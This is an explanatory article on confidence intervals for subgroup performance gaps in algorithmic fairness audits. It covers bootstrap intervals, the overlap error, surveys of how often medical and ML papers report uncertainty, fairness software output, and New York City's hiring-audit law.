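# Confidence intervals for subgroup performance gaps in algorithmic fairness audits: how often they are reported and why they are hard to compute

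## Performance gaps and what a confidence interval says about them

An algorithmic fairness audit compares how well software works for different groups of people. The software might predict which defendants will reoffend, which patients have pneumonia or which job applicants deserve an interview. An auditor collects its predictions for people whose true outcomes are on record, calculates an error rate for each group and compares the rates. Cherian and Candès (2023) note in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that an auditor can do this without access to the model's inner workings, using its predictions on data that the developer kept out of training. Papers that introduce a new model often include the same comparison among their benchmark results.

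The best-known subject of such an audit is COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants by their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained its scores and the defendants' records over the following two years, and found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Cherian and Candès later ran their own method on 6,781 of these records. But a court deciding whether to keep the tool cares about future defendants. A gap measured on 6,781 past cases is only an estimate of the gap for them, and a different batch of cases from the same courts would have produced a somewhat larger or smaller gap.

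The usual check for discrimination compares a single number (a point estimate) with a fixed threshold, according to Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, so it treats a subgroup of ten people the same as one of 10,000. This leads to two mistakes that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists: auditors mistake random fluctuation for bias, and they overlook small but real disparities in large groups. The direct remedy is to report a confidence interval with the estimate.

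### Rates, and ways of comparing them

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, audited a pneumonia detector on 1,000 chest X-rays, 250 each from men with pneumonia, men without it, women with pneumonia and women without it. The detector flagged 205 of the men with pneumonia and 200 of the women with pneumonia. It also raised false alarms for 55 of the men without pneumonia and 73 of the women without pneumonia.

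These counts give four rates. The true positive rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition whom the algorithm correctly flags. It is 82% for men and 80% for women. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the algorithm wrongly flags, 22% for men and 29% for women. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity. Accuracy is the share of all people classified correctly, 80% for men and 75% for women. The selection rate is the share of all people whom the algorithm flags, rightly or wrongly, 52% for men and 55% for women. The selection rate matters most in hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

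A performance gap is the difference between two subgroups' values of the same measure. The detector's gap between the sexes is 2 points on the true positive rate and 7 on the false positive rate, so the size of the gap depends on which rate the auditor picks. The choice of measure can also change which group the model appears to favor. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) has a table, without intervals, in which the model is more accurate for Black patients than for White patients (0.786 against 0.750). Yet among patients who actually were candidates for a bed, it caught 54% of Black patients and 65% of White patients.

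The measures also use different numbers of people. In the X-ray audit, accuracy uses all 500 women, while the true positive rate uses only the 250 who had pneumonia. Most conditions are rare, so in a test set that hasn't been deliberately balanced, the true positive rate uses a much smaller share of the people.

Auditors can then compare the two rates by subtracting one from the other or by dividing. The false positive counts above give a difference of about 7 percentage points and a ratio of 1.33, meaning the false positive rate is a third higher for women. If auditors instead compare the rates of correct negative results for the same patients, the difference is still about 7 points, but the ratio is 0.91. American employment law has long used ratios. Its four-fifths rule treats a selection process as suspect when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. *Algorithmic bias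 in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes a version of this rule for medical models that accepts ratios between 0.80 and 1.25.

With more than two groups, a common summary is the largest rate minus the smallest. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies this to selection rates and calls it "demographic parity difference". It treats values below 0.1 as broadly acceptable but notes that this cut-off is a research convention with no legal force. A related summary, equalized odds difference, is the larger of the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap. Other auditors compare each subgroup with everyone outside it, or with the whole population. Cherian and Candès compared 58 COMPAS subgroups with the whole population, looking for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above the overall rate. Many of these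 subgroups were intersectional, meaning they were defined by two or more attributes at once, such as race and age.

### The standard error, the interval and the bootstrap

Suppose an algorithm classifies 225 men and gets 90% of them right. On another 225 men from the same population, it might get 88% or 93% right. The standard error measures how much this rate typically varies from one sample to the next. For a rate p measured on n people, the textbook formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives √(0.90 × 0.10/225) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many people.

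In the simplest case, a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the 225 men, it runs from about 0.861 to 0.939. This formula works badly for small groups or rates near 0 or 1, and better ones exist. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea of a confidence interval in 1934. The 95% describes his procedure. If auditors drew many samples and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

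Greenland and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true rate over many repetitions, provided that every assumption behind them holds. It is often misread as the probability that the true rate lies between 0.861 and 0.939, but this particular interval either contains the true rate or does not. To calculate the probability that the true rate lies in a given range, a statistician has to add assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand, and the result is called a Bayesian credible interval. The 95% also doesn't apply to where the next estimate will fall. A second audit of the same size has only an 83% chance of producing an estimate inside the first audit's interval, because the second estimate has sampling error of its own.

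These misreadings are not confined to beginners. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. All six were false. About 2% of the participants rejected all six, and experience made practically no difference. (Other researchers have disputed the wording of that questionnaire, though studies with other questions also found high error rates.)

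Many quantities have no simple formula for a confidence interval, so the usual tool is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by drawing from the existing one. From a test set of 1,000 people, a computer picks 1,000 at random *with replacement*, so some people appear two or three times and others not at all. It recomputes the gap on this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting gaps, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. The method does not require the measure to be a simple rate, which explains why fairness papers use it so heavily.

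However, the draw has to match how the data were collected. If one patient contributed five X-rays, the computer should draw patients and include all five images each time it draws that patient. Wang (2026), in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives an equivalent example for language models. Filling each of ten prompt templates with 100 different names does not produce 1,000 independent data points, and an interval that assumes it does will be too narrow.

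### Three kinds of plus-or-minus

Some papers give an interval for each group, some give an interval for the gap between groups, and others give a mean and standard deviation over several training runs. These look alike on the page, but only the interval for the gap shows whether the groups differ on this test.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness corrections for early warning systems, reports its confidence intervals group by group. It has 216 bootstrap intervals, one for every combination of method, attribute, group and measure, including intervals for a group of only 42 people. Readers can see how precisely the study estimated each rate, but they have to do more arithmetic to assess the gap between two rates.

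*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports a confidence interval for the gap itself. Prior authorization is the step at which an American health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment in advance, and Anterior's software had an error rate of 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. The gap is −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.74 to 0.65. The auditors had decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 5 points in either direction. The whole interval is well within that margin, which is positive evidence that any sex gap in the sampled population is small. This is a far stronger result than failing to find a gap.

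Wang's primer gives an invented example in which a system selects 12 of 40 people in one group (30%) and 80 of 200 in another (40%). The interval for the gap runs from −26 points to +6. It contains zero, as Anterior's does, but is also compatible with a very large disparity. Reporting "no disparity" would be wrong, and so would reporting a 10-point disparity as established. Wang advises auditors in this position to gather more data, avoid confident claims either way and consider whether the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime. Printing the interval seems to make readers less likely to mistake such a result for evidence of no disparity. In a study of Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues cite, 39% took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when the same kind of result was presented as an interval.

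The standard deviation over training runs is the easiest to misread. Training a neural network involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so running the same procedure twice gives two different models. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports results from five training runs of a model that predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. The average gap in prediction rates by gender was 0.149 ± 0.010. All five models were tested on the same 1,000 documents, only 69 of which fell in the smaller gender group, so the spread between runs does not include the error that comes from which documents were sampled. If a model predicts some article for a fifth of those 69, sampling error alone gives that rate a standard error of nearly 0.05, although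 this is not strictly comparable with the 0.010, which belongs to an average over seven articles.

El Kacemi and colleagues make this distinction clear and also report bootstrap intervals over the test documents, but many readers will still take "±" to mean a confidence interval.

### The overlap error

Two groups can differ in performance even when their confidence intervals overlap. Readers given an interval for each group but none for the gap naturally check for overlap and, if they find it, conclude that the groups do not differ. This rule errs in a predictable direction, by missing real differences.

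Take two groups with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.83, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their 95% intervals are 0.861 to 0.939 and 0.791 to 0.869. They overlap between 0.861 and 0.869, so by the rule there is no difference. Now compute the interval for the gap. When the groups consist of different people, their errors are independent and partly cancel, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

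√(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028

The gap is 0.07, with a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.028, or about 0.055. The interval therefore runs from about 0.015 to 0.125 and excludes zero.

The overlap rule adds the two standard errors together, so it detects a gap only above 1.96 × 0.04 = 0.078. The correct threshold is 0.055, and the rule misses every gap between those two figures. For groups with equal standard errors, it raises a false alarm about once in 180 audits instead of once in 20. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* (2013), an ecology paper, gave a similar result. In one typical set of 10,000 runs, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, and they had to be narrowed to 84% intervals before overlap behaved like an ordinary test at the 5% level.

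Separate intervals can still settle some comparisons. Greenland and colleagues point out that the difference between two groups is significant at the 5% level if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and is not significant if either interval contains the other group's point estimate. In the worked example, the intervals overlap but neither contains the other group's point estimate, so they don't settle whether the difference is significant.

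The X-ray audit does too. Haupt and colleagues reported intervals for each sex and for the gap, so readers can see what result the overlap rule would have given. AUROC in the table is the chance that the model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it.

| Measure | Men (95% interval) | Women (95% interval) | Gap, men minus women (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
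| AUROC | 0.882 (0.856 to 0.906) | 0.837 (0.804 to 0.868) | 0.045 (0.002 to 0.091) |
| False positive rate | 0.220 (0.171 to 0.274) | 0.293 (0.236 to 0.350) | −0.073 (−0.145 to −0.006) |
| True positive rate | 0.820 (0.778 to 0.861) | 0.800 (0.751 to 0.845) | 0.020 (−0.049 to 0.090) |

The men's and women's intervals overlap in every row and for all six measures in the paper, so an auditor using the overlap rule would have cleared the detector. Yet for three of the six measures, the interval for the gap excludes zero. It does so narrowly, and checking six measures on one sample makes it more likely that at least one interval excludes zero by chance. Still, that auditor would have missed the main finding, the excess of false alarms among women.

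In the same paper, the estimated AUROC gap fell by 0.019, to 0.026, after the researchers retrained the detector to be fairer. The confidence interval for the gap excluded zero before retraining and included it afterward, running from −0.018 to 0.069. This does not establish that the gap shrank, because the paper reports no interval for the change itself.

Other medical papers from 2026 apply the overlap rule outright. *Hybrid Multimodal Fusion of Raw ECG Signals and Derived Measurements* (2026), on a model that classifies stroke from heart recordings, reports "no clear performance gap by sex" because the intervals for men and women overlapped. The AUROCs were 0.837 and 0.826, so a proper calculation may well support this conclusion, but the overlap does not justify it.

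*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports that its model ranked White patients' risks less well than Black patients' (0.689 against 0.712 on a measure equivalent to AUROC) and less well than men's (0.734). The paper plays down these gaps because the intervals "overlapped substantially", and describes the results as support for equitable performance. But the intervals for White patients and men do not overlap, since the first ends at 0.716 and the second begins at 0.717. The gap between Black and White patients is 0.023, and the printed intervals imply an interval of roughly −0.008 to 0.054 for that gap. This includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 0.05, and the paper does not discuss whether a gap that large would be equitable.

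Wang's primer therefore includes "Compare groups directly" among its five opening recommendations. It also recommends reporting the size of every subgroup together with an interval, being careful when running many tests (100 comparisons at the 5% level yield about five false alarms even if no disparity exists), and watching for data points that are not independent. Finally, it recommends checking who the outliers are before dropping them, because in a fairness audit they are often the people the system treated worst.

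### Errors that no sampling interval covers

All of these intervals describe only sampling uncertainty, the variation that comes from testing on one set of people rather than another. The test set may not resemble the people the algorithm will be used on, and Wang warns that an interval does not correct for a filtered log or a biased sample. The outcome labels may be wrong, and wrong more often for one group than another. Group membership may be missing or guessed. El Kacemi and colleagues found 136 ethnic minority cases in the test set when they used keywords, but 59 when they used software that recognises names of groups. Training the same model again would also give a different gap. Finally, the auditors may have chosen which groups and measures to report after seeing the results, which violates an assumption that Greenland and colleagues call even more crucial than random sampling. A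 test set ten times larger would make the interval about a third as wide but would not reduce any of these errors.

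## Surveys of how often papers and software report uncertainty

The chest X-ray study in the previous section reported a confidence interval for every gap, which seems to be unusual for an audit. The evidence for this is indirect. In the surveys below, reviewers counted whether papers gave results by group and whether those results came with any uncertainty, but none counted intervals for gaps.

### Papers without results by group

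For *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed and a register of products approved for sale in Europe in November 2024. They found 545 studies that had tested 252 commercially available radiology software products on patients. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age band or race. Only 83 gave the product's performance for any of those groups, and six of the 83 omitted the number of patients in the groups. The other 77 studies, 14% of the total, reported both performance and group size, the minimum a reader needs to judge a gap.

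| Attribute | Studies with patient numbers by group | Studies with performance by group | Studies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |

The age figures are odd. Most researchers who divided their patients into age bands went on to report performance for them, but 27 of the 67 studies with results by age did not give the size of the bands. Without the sizes, nobody can work out a standard error afterward. Results by race are almost absent. (Sex comparisons were impossible in 92 of the 545 studies, which concerned organs such as the breast or prostate.)

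Readers can learn very little about a small group from an overall figure. Walston and colleagues illustrate this with Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays and the most studied product in their collection. Its sensitivity averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If every patient the program missed were a woman, its sensitivity would be 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%, for women and 100% for men. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, as Asian patients typically did in the datasets that recorded race, an overall sensitivity of 84% is compatible with a sensitivity of zero, although nobody expects errors to fall that unevenly. Both calculations assume that the disease is equally common in every group.

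Walston and colleagues also conclude, more firmly than their numbers support, that reporting by group has not become more common despite years of calls for it. They estimate that the odds of a study giving performance by group rose by 3.9% with each year of publication, with a 95% interval from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise. Compounded over ten years, that interval runs from a fall of about a third to more than a tripling. The survey failed to detect an improvement, but it did not show that there was none, and Wang's primer warns auditors against confusing the two. The result for manufacturer funding is similarly uncertain, since funded studies were about as likely as others to give results by group, but the interval runs from half the odds to nearly twice the odds. One author designed and carried out the survey, so errors in selecting studies are also possible.

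Many of the studies would have been too small to measure subgroup gaps precisely even if they had reported everything. Walston and colleagues checked whether each of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detectors had enough patients to estimate sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points for men and women separately. Fourteen of the datasets probably did not. One study from Lesotho and South Africa had 139 patients with tuberculosis but needed 139 of each sex. The researchers acknowledge that this standard is lenient. An audit that measures each sex's sensitivity to within 5 points measures the gap only to within about 7 (5 × √2).

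These are studies of commercial products, which often appear in specialist journals with little space for extra analyses. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) covers 45 highly cited papers from journals with high impact factors, 23 on models that predict heart disease and 22 on models that predict severe COVID-19. Yet none of them used a fairness metric, such as equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates between groups.

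Despite that zero, it was "somewhat common" for the same papers to compare AUROC between men and women or between racial groups. The reviewers did not treat such comparisons as fairness metrics, and they give no figure for how many papers made them. The zero therefore shows that a vocabulary from computer science had not reached these medical researchers by November 2023, when the reviewers ran their search, not that nobody had looked for gaps.

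The reviewers suggest two causes, a shortage of diverse data and confusion about which metric to use. The shortage cannot explain every case. One of the heart disease studies used more than 9 million patient records. Over 85% belonged to people who were White or had no recorded ethnicity, which still leaves roughly a million people from other ethnic groups. Confidence intervals for the larger groups would be very narrow.

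### Uncertainty beside the results for each group

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviews 87 papers from January 2019 to August 2026 and scores each on ten reporting items. Seventy-two papers gave the size of every subgroup they analyzed, and 38 (44%) gave a confidence interval or standard error for subgroup performance. At least 34 papers therefore reported subgroup sizes but not the uncertainty in the model's performance on those subgroups. Only 19 analyzed intersectional subgroups, which are usually the smallest and so have the widest intervals.

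The 44% covers only papers that gave results by group. Alluhaibi made this a condition for including primary studies, and discarded 92 papers at the final stage of selection because they did not meet it. Adding those 92 back gives 38 out of 179, or 21%. The 44% reflects only failures to report uncertainty, while the 21% also reflects failures to report results by group at all. Even the 21% is probably higher than the figure for diagnostic AI in general, because the search was limited to papers that used words like "fairness", "disparity" or "algorithmic bias".

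The 87 papers include some reviews and tutorials, which probably also lowers the figure, because they have few results of their own to put an interval on and scored a point only if they printed one. Alluhaibi did most of the work alone, including the first screening and data extraction, but a second assessor checked the scores behind the 44%, so they are more reliable than the rest.

A paper earned its point by giving an interval for each group's result, even if it gave none for the gap, so the share with an interval for the gap could be far below 44%. Such gaps tend to be repeated without intervals. For example, Alluhaibi's own summary table lists another study's differences in true positive rate on two public collections of chest X-rays, with no interval for any of them. The differences range from 0.062 between the sexes to 0.281 between White and Black patients.

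Walston and colleagues did not record how many of their 77 radiology studies gave confidence intervals. If intervals were as common there as in Alluhaibi's collection, about 6% of the studies of commercial products would contain a subgroup result with its uncertainty. This is a rough guess, because Alluhaibi's collection consists of papers about bias, whereas most of the papers in Walston's set out to test a product's overall performance.

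Missing uncertainty also prevents anyone from combining audits, because pooling studies normally means giving more weight to the precise ones, which requires a standard error from each. Alluhaibi found 46 papers with usable numbers, but only 12 of them gave subgroup sizes, uncertainty and, where relevant, the cut-off above which the model flagged a patient. Even with better reporting, an average of the five imaging studies that Alluhaibi compared most closely would have had no clear meaning, because each defined the disparity differently.

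Part of the problem may be the metrics available to researchers. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) cataloged 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers. They write that fairness metrics "rarely report confidence intervals", even though the groups often differ greatly in size and many are small. An earlier version, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), covers 62 metrics from 41 papers and says the same of "most" of them. Neither version gives a count, so the statement is the judgment of statisticians who read the papers closely rather than a measured frequency.

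It also concerns something slightly different from what Alluhaibi counted. Researchers who propose a metric usually give a formula for the estimate but no method for computing an interval, so anyone who later adopts the metric has to work out how to compute one. This is usually possible, and Matos and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, or an exact formula where one exists. But they found that many of the 63 metrics have had little testing on medical data, so a user may not know how well a bootstrap interval works for them.

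*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers far more papers, 467 in all, but does not report how many gave confidence intervals. The information it lists as extracted from each paper includes the type of data, the attributes compared, the definition of fairness and the method of correction, but not uncertainty. The review does note that researchers frequently compared performance between subgroups and took variation as evidence of bias. If any variation counted, this practice would find bias nearly everywhere, because two groups in a finite test set almost never get exactly the same score.

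Liu and colleagues also found that 308 of the 467 papers (66%) used only public datasets. Other researchers could therefore calculate many of the missing intervals if the original authors released their models or predictions.

### The same omission in overall results

Researchers who report a subgroup gap without a confidence interval are often following the custom of their field. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation, the tracing of organs or tumors in images, from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. Two researchers read each paper independently. Although 83% of the papers claimed to have beaten the state of the art, 54.8% gave no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval for the model's performance.

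Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the missing intervals for the 77 papers that gave enough information. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the software's outline overlaps the correct one. The median interval for the winning method was 0.03 wide, while its median lead over the runner-up was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's score fell inside the winner's interval.

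Because both methods processed the same images, that last check is not conclusive, although it would be for two groups of different people. A difficult image tends to lower both scores, so part of the sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A lead of 0.01 may therefore be more reliable than it appears from the interval.

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues took this into account in a follow-up study, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025). They added the conference's 126 papers on classification, in which software assigns each image to a category, for a total of 347 papers. They estimated from other datasets how closely two methods usually agree on the same images, and used this to calculate the probability that a paper's claimed winner was actually no better than its runner-up. The probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of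 the segmentation papers, and exceeded 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers contained a significance test.

Classification came out worse even though its test sets were larger, with a median of 500 images against 62. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that an outline provides much more information than a classification, because it can be right or wrong at every pixel rather than once per image. This is a problem for fairness audits, because most of the gaps they measure are differences in rates of right or wrong answers.

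Auditors also lose the advantage of testing on the same images. Men and women in a test set are different people, so their sampling errors do not cancel as two models' errors do. If a test set has 250 images of men and 250 of women, and accuracy is about 90% for both, the interval for the gap is roughly ±5 percentage points. If the smaller group has only 50 of the 500 images, the interval is roughly ±9 points. A conference paper with a typical test set could therefore miss a large disparity, and readers could not tell that from the paper if it reported no interval.

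Figures from outside medicine are scarcer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (tests) for language models, all from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these papers, 16% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. An error bar of any kind would seem to qualify, so the share with a proper confidence interval may be lower. The figure is also approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 over the 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

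For many benchmarks, a confidence interval would be hard to interpret because the standard formulas assume that the test questions are a random sample of all the questions the researchers care about. Only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. The rest used other methods, such as picking questions by fixed rules or taking whatever was already available.

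None of these surveys covers fairness papers in computer science, the field that most fairness metrics come from, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. The closest figures are the 44% for papers on bias in diagnostic AI and the 16% for language-model benchmarks, and it isn't obvious which is the better guide. Medical journals have reported intervals for longer, which suggests that the rate in computer science is below 44%. But people who write about fairness may think harder about small groups than people who write benchmarks. The reviewers of the 45 prominent medical papers describe point estimates as "common practice" in fairness research generally, but they cite no count.

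### What guidelines and checklists ask for

Authors who omit intervals are often ignoring advice. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, stresses the importance of confidence intervals in its recommendations to manufacturers. They also say that people in medical imaging still rarely follow advice on intervals, such as that in TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on how to report clinical prediction models. Alluhaibi drew on TRIPOD+AI and three other guidelines to compile the ten reporting items, which include uncertainty for subgroup results.

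The guidelines are vaguer about fairness itself. Matos and colleagues, who include TRIPOD+AI's first author, Gary Collins, looked at TRIPOD+AI and two other sets of recommendations for medical AI, and concluded that all three treat fairness "with caution and minimal specificity". They think the guidelines cannot be more specific until researchers agree on what a fairness metric is. Authors who follow the guidelines therefore get clear advice to report uncertainty, but much less help in deciding which gap to report it for.

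Conferences tend to use checklists, which authors can satisfy without reporting sampling error. One item on the MICCAI checklist is for reporting an average with some "variation (e.g., error bars)". An author can satisfy it with a standard deviation over training runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), like El Kacemi and colleagues' ± 0.010. The item does not require sampling error, or separate error bars for each group or for the gap between groups.

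Readers often can't tell which kind of variation a paper is reporting. About a fifth of the segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023 reported a standard deviation, and 62% of those did not specify how it was computed. It might describe the spread between images, between training runs or between splits of the data. A reader who knows the number of images can compute a confidence interval from the spread between images, but not from the spread between training runs.

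Authors can also answer that a checklist item does not apply to their paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and its organizers later reported the answers. According to the figures Christodoulou and colleagues quote, authors saw value in clearly defining their metrics and statistics for 87% of papers, yet judged error bars not applicable to the results of 36%. Some of these were presumably theoretical papers without experiments, for which the answer was correct, but the organizers still called the combination surprising. The term "error bars" is also as loose as "variation", so authors who report them can again base them on training runs alone.

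As Walston and colleagues explain, FDA clearance or a European CE mark indicates that a medical product performs appropriately for its intended use. It does not establish that the product works equally well for women, older patients or ethnic minorities. Manufacturers also do not have to publish the evidence they submit to regulators in a peer-reviewed journal, so outsiders may never see confidence intervals for subgroups even where a company has calculated them.

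### What fairness software prints

Many auditors calculate gaps with a software library, and the numbers in its default output are probably the most likely to reach the final report. Two recent tools add measures of uncertainty to that output in different ways. *fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a package for the statistical language R, and *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a toolbox for medical imaging. The table describes two older libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, based on what the developers of the newer tools say about them.

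| Tool | Result for each group | Result for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| fairmetrics | Estimate | Estimates of the difference and the ratio, each with a 95% interval |
| meval | Estimate with a 95% interval | Significance test |
| Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 | Estimate without uncertainty, according to Smith and colleagues | No significance test, according to Sutariya and Petersen |

The fairmetrics package produces the output closest to what an auditor needs. Smith and colleagues demonstrate it on a model that predicts a 28-day outcome for intensive-care patients. The model missed 38% of the women who had the outcome and 62% of the men. The package reports the gap as −0.24, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.09, and the ratio as 0.61, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.86. The disparity is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

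Two other lines of the same printout show why the interval matters when the gap is small. Accuracy was 87% for women and 88% for men, and the interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 0.03. An auditor who had set a tolerance margin of 5 points in advance could just about call the accuracies equivalent. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really had the outcome, was 62% for women and 66% for men. That 4-point gap also looks small, but its interval runs from −0.21 to 0.13, so the model's warnings might be far less reliable for women than for men, or noticeably more reliable.

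The main limitation is that fairmetrics compares only two groups. The description of the April 2026 version still restricts it to "binary protected attributes" (Gao, Smith and colleagues, *fairmetrics*, 2026). An auditor with five racial groups has to merge some of them, or compare them one pair at a time and correct for multiple comparisons separately.

Sutariya and Petersen built meval for cases with many subgroups and combinations of attributes, which fairmetrics does not cover. The user sets a minimum group size, and the toolbox calculates a confidence interval for every subgroup's performance. It then tests whether each subgroup differs from a comparison group, corrects for the number of tests and marks significant differences with stars. Sutariya and Petersen do not describe an interval for the gap itself.

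The chart shows an interval for each group, so readers may check whether the intervals overlap, which the previous section warned against. The stars come from a separate and better calculation, but where there is no star, readers cannot tell how large the gap could still be. In a demonstration on 1,757 chest X-rays from five racial groups, Sutariya and Petersen report a significant gap in a model's specificity but no significant difference in AUROC. An interval for the AUROC gap would have shown whether the AUROCs were close or the test was too small to tell.

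meval compares a model's performance for women under 25 with its performance for people who are neither female nor under 25, mostly older men. This excludes young men and older women. A significant result might therefore reflect sex, age or the combination, a distinction that matters to an auditor studying intersectional disparities. Sutariya and Petersen chose this design because testing every pair of subgroups would require so many statistical corrections that real differences could be missed.

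Sutariya and Petersen write that neither of the older libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, provides statistical tests. Smith and colleagues write that existing fairness software gives no measure of uncertainty at all. Both groups were introducing an alternative, and libraries change between versions, so an auditor should check the current documentation for optional features before relying on either statement. The library matters less for a difference between two simple rates, because anyone with the four counts can calculate the interval by hand in a few minutes.

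## What published hiring audits report in New York City

New York City law requires some employers to publish those counts. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, mandates a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. The audits cover similar groups and measures and are on public websites, so anyone can check how auditors treat uncertainty.

### What employers must publish

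The law applies to employers and employment agencies in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines such a tool as software whose score, ranking or recommendation is used as the only basis for a decision, given more weight than any other criterion, or used to overrule a human conclusion. The employer must have the tool audited by someone with no financial stake in the employer or the software vendor, and must stop using it if the latest audit is more than a year old.

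The auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The employer must post the ratios on its website, along with the rates, the number of applicants in each group, an explanation of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

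The rule does not require a confidence interval, a standard error or a significance test, though auditors may add them. Auditors must normally use records from the tool's real use, but may use other "test data" if those records are too few for "a statistically significant bias audit". The department does not define this phrase, and it makes little sense if taken literally. Statistical significance describes a difference between groups, and a fair tool should rarely produce a significant difference, however many people apply. The department presumably means "enough data", but it does not say how much is enough.

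The law also sets no pass mark, and the department's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* confirms that it does not require employers to take any specific action because of an audit's results. Readers therefore tend to use the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines, which generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the same guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. New York modeled its calculations on the section of the guidelines that contains these qualifications, but did not adopt them.

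### The interval for an impact ratio

Suppose a tool selects 10 of 50 applicants in one group and 60 of 200 in another. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

To put an interval around a ratio, statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm. A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its sampling errors are lopsided, and taking the logarithm makes them more symmetrical. If a tool selects *a* of *n* people in the first group and *b* of *m* in the second, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately

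√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

Here the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/10 − 1/50 + 1/60 − 1/200), or 0.303. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.593, so the 95% interval runs from 0.67 × e^(−0.593) to 0.67 × e^(0.593), or about 0.37 to 1.21.

The estimate fails the four-fifths benchmark, but the data are compatible with anything from equal selection rates to a rate in the first group barely a third of that in the second. If the two observed rates stayed the same, it would take slightly more than twice as many applicants to show that a disparity exists, with an interval that excludes 1, and more than ten times as many to show that it violates the benchmark, with an interval entirely below 0.8.

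Job applicants are unlikely to learn any of this. *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' public summary of one audit, says that a ratio below 0.8 means one group is being selected at a "significantly lower rate", but the difference in the example above is not statistically significant.

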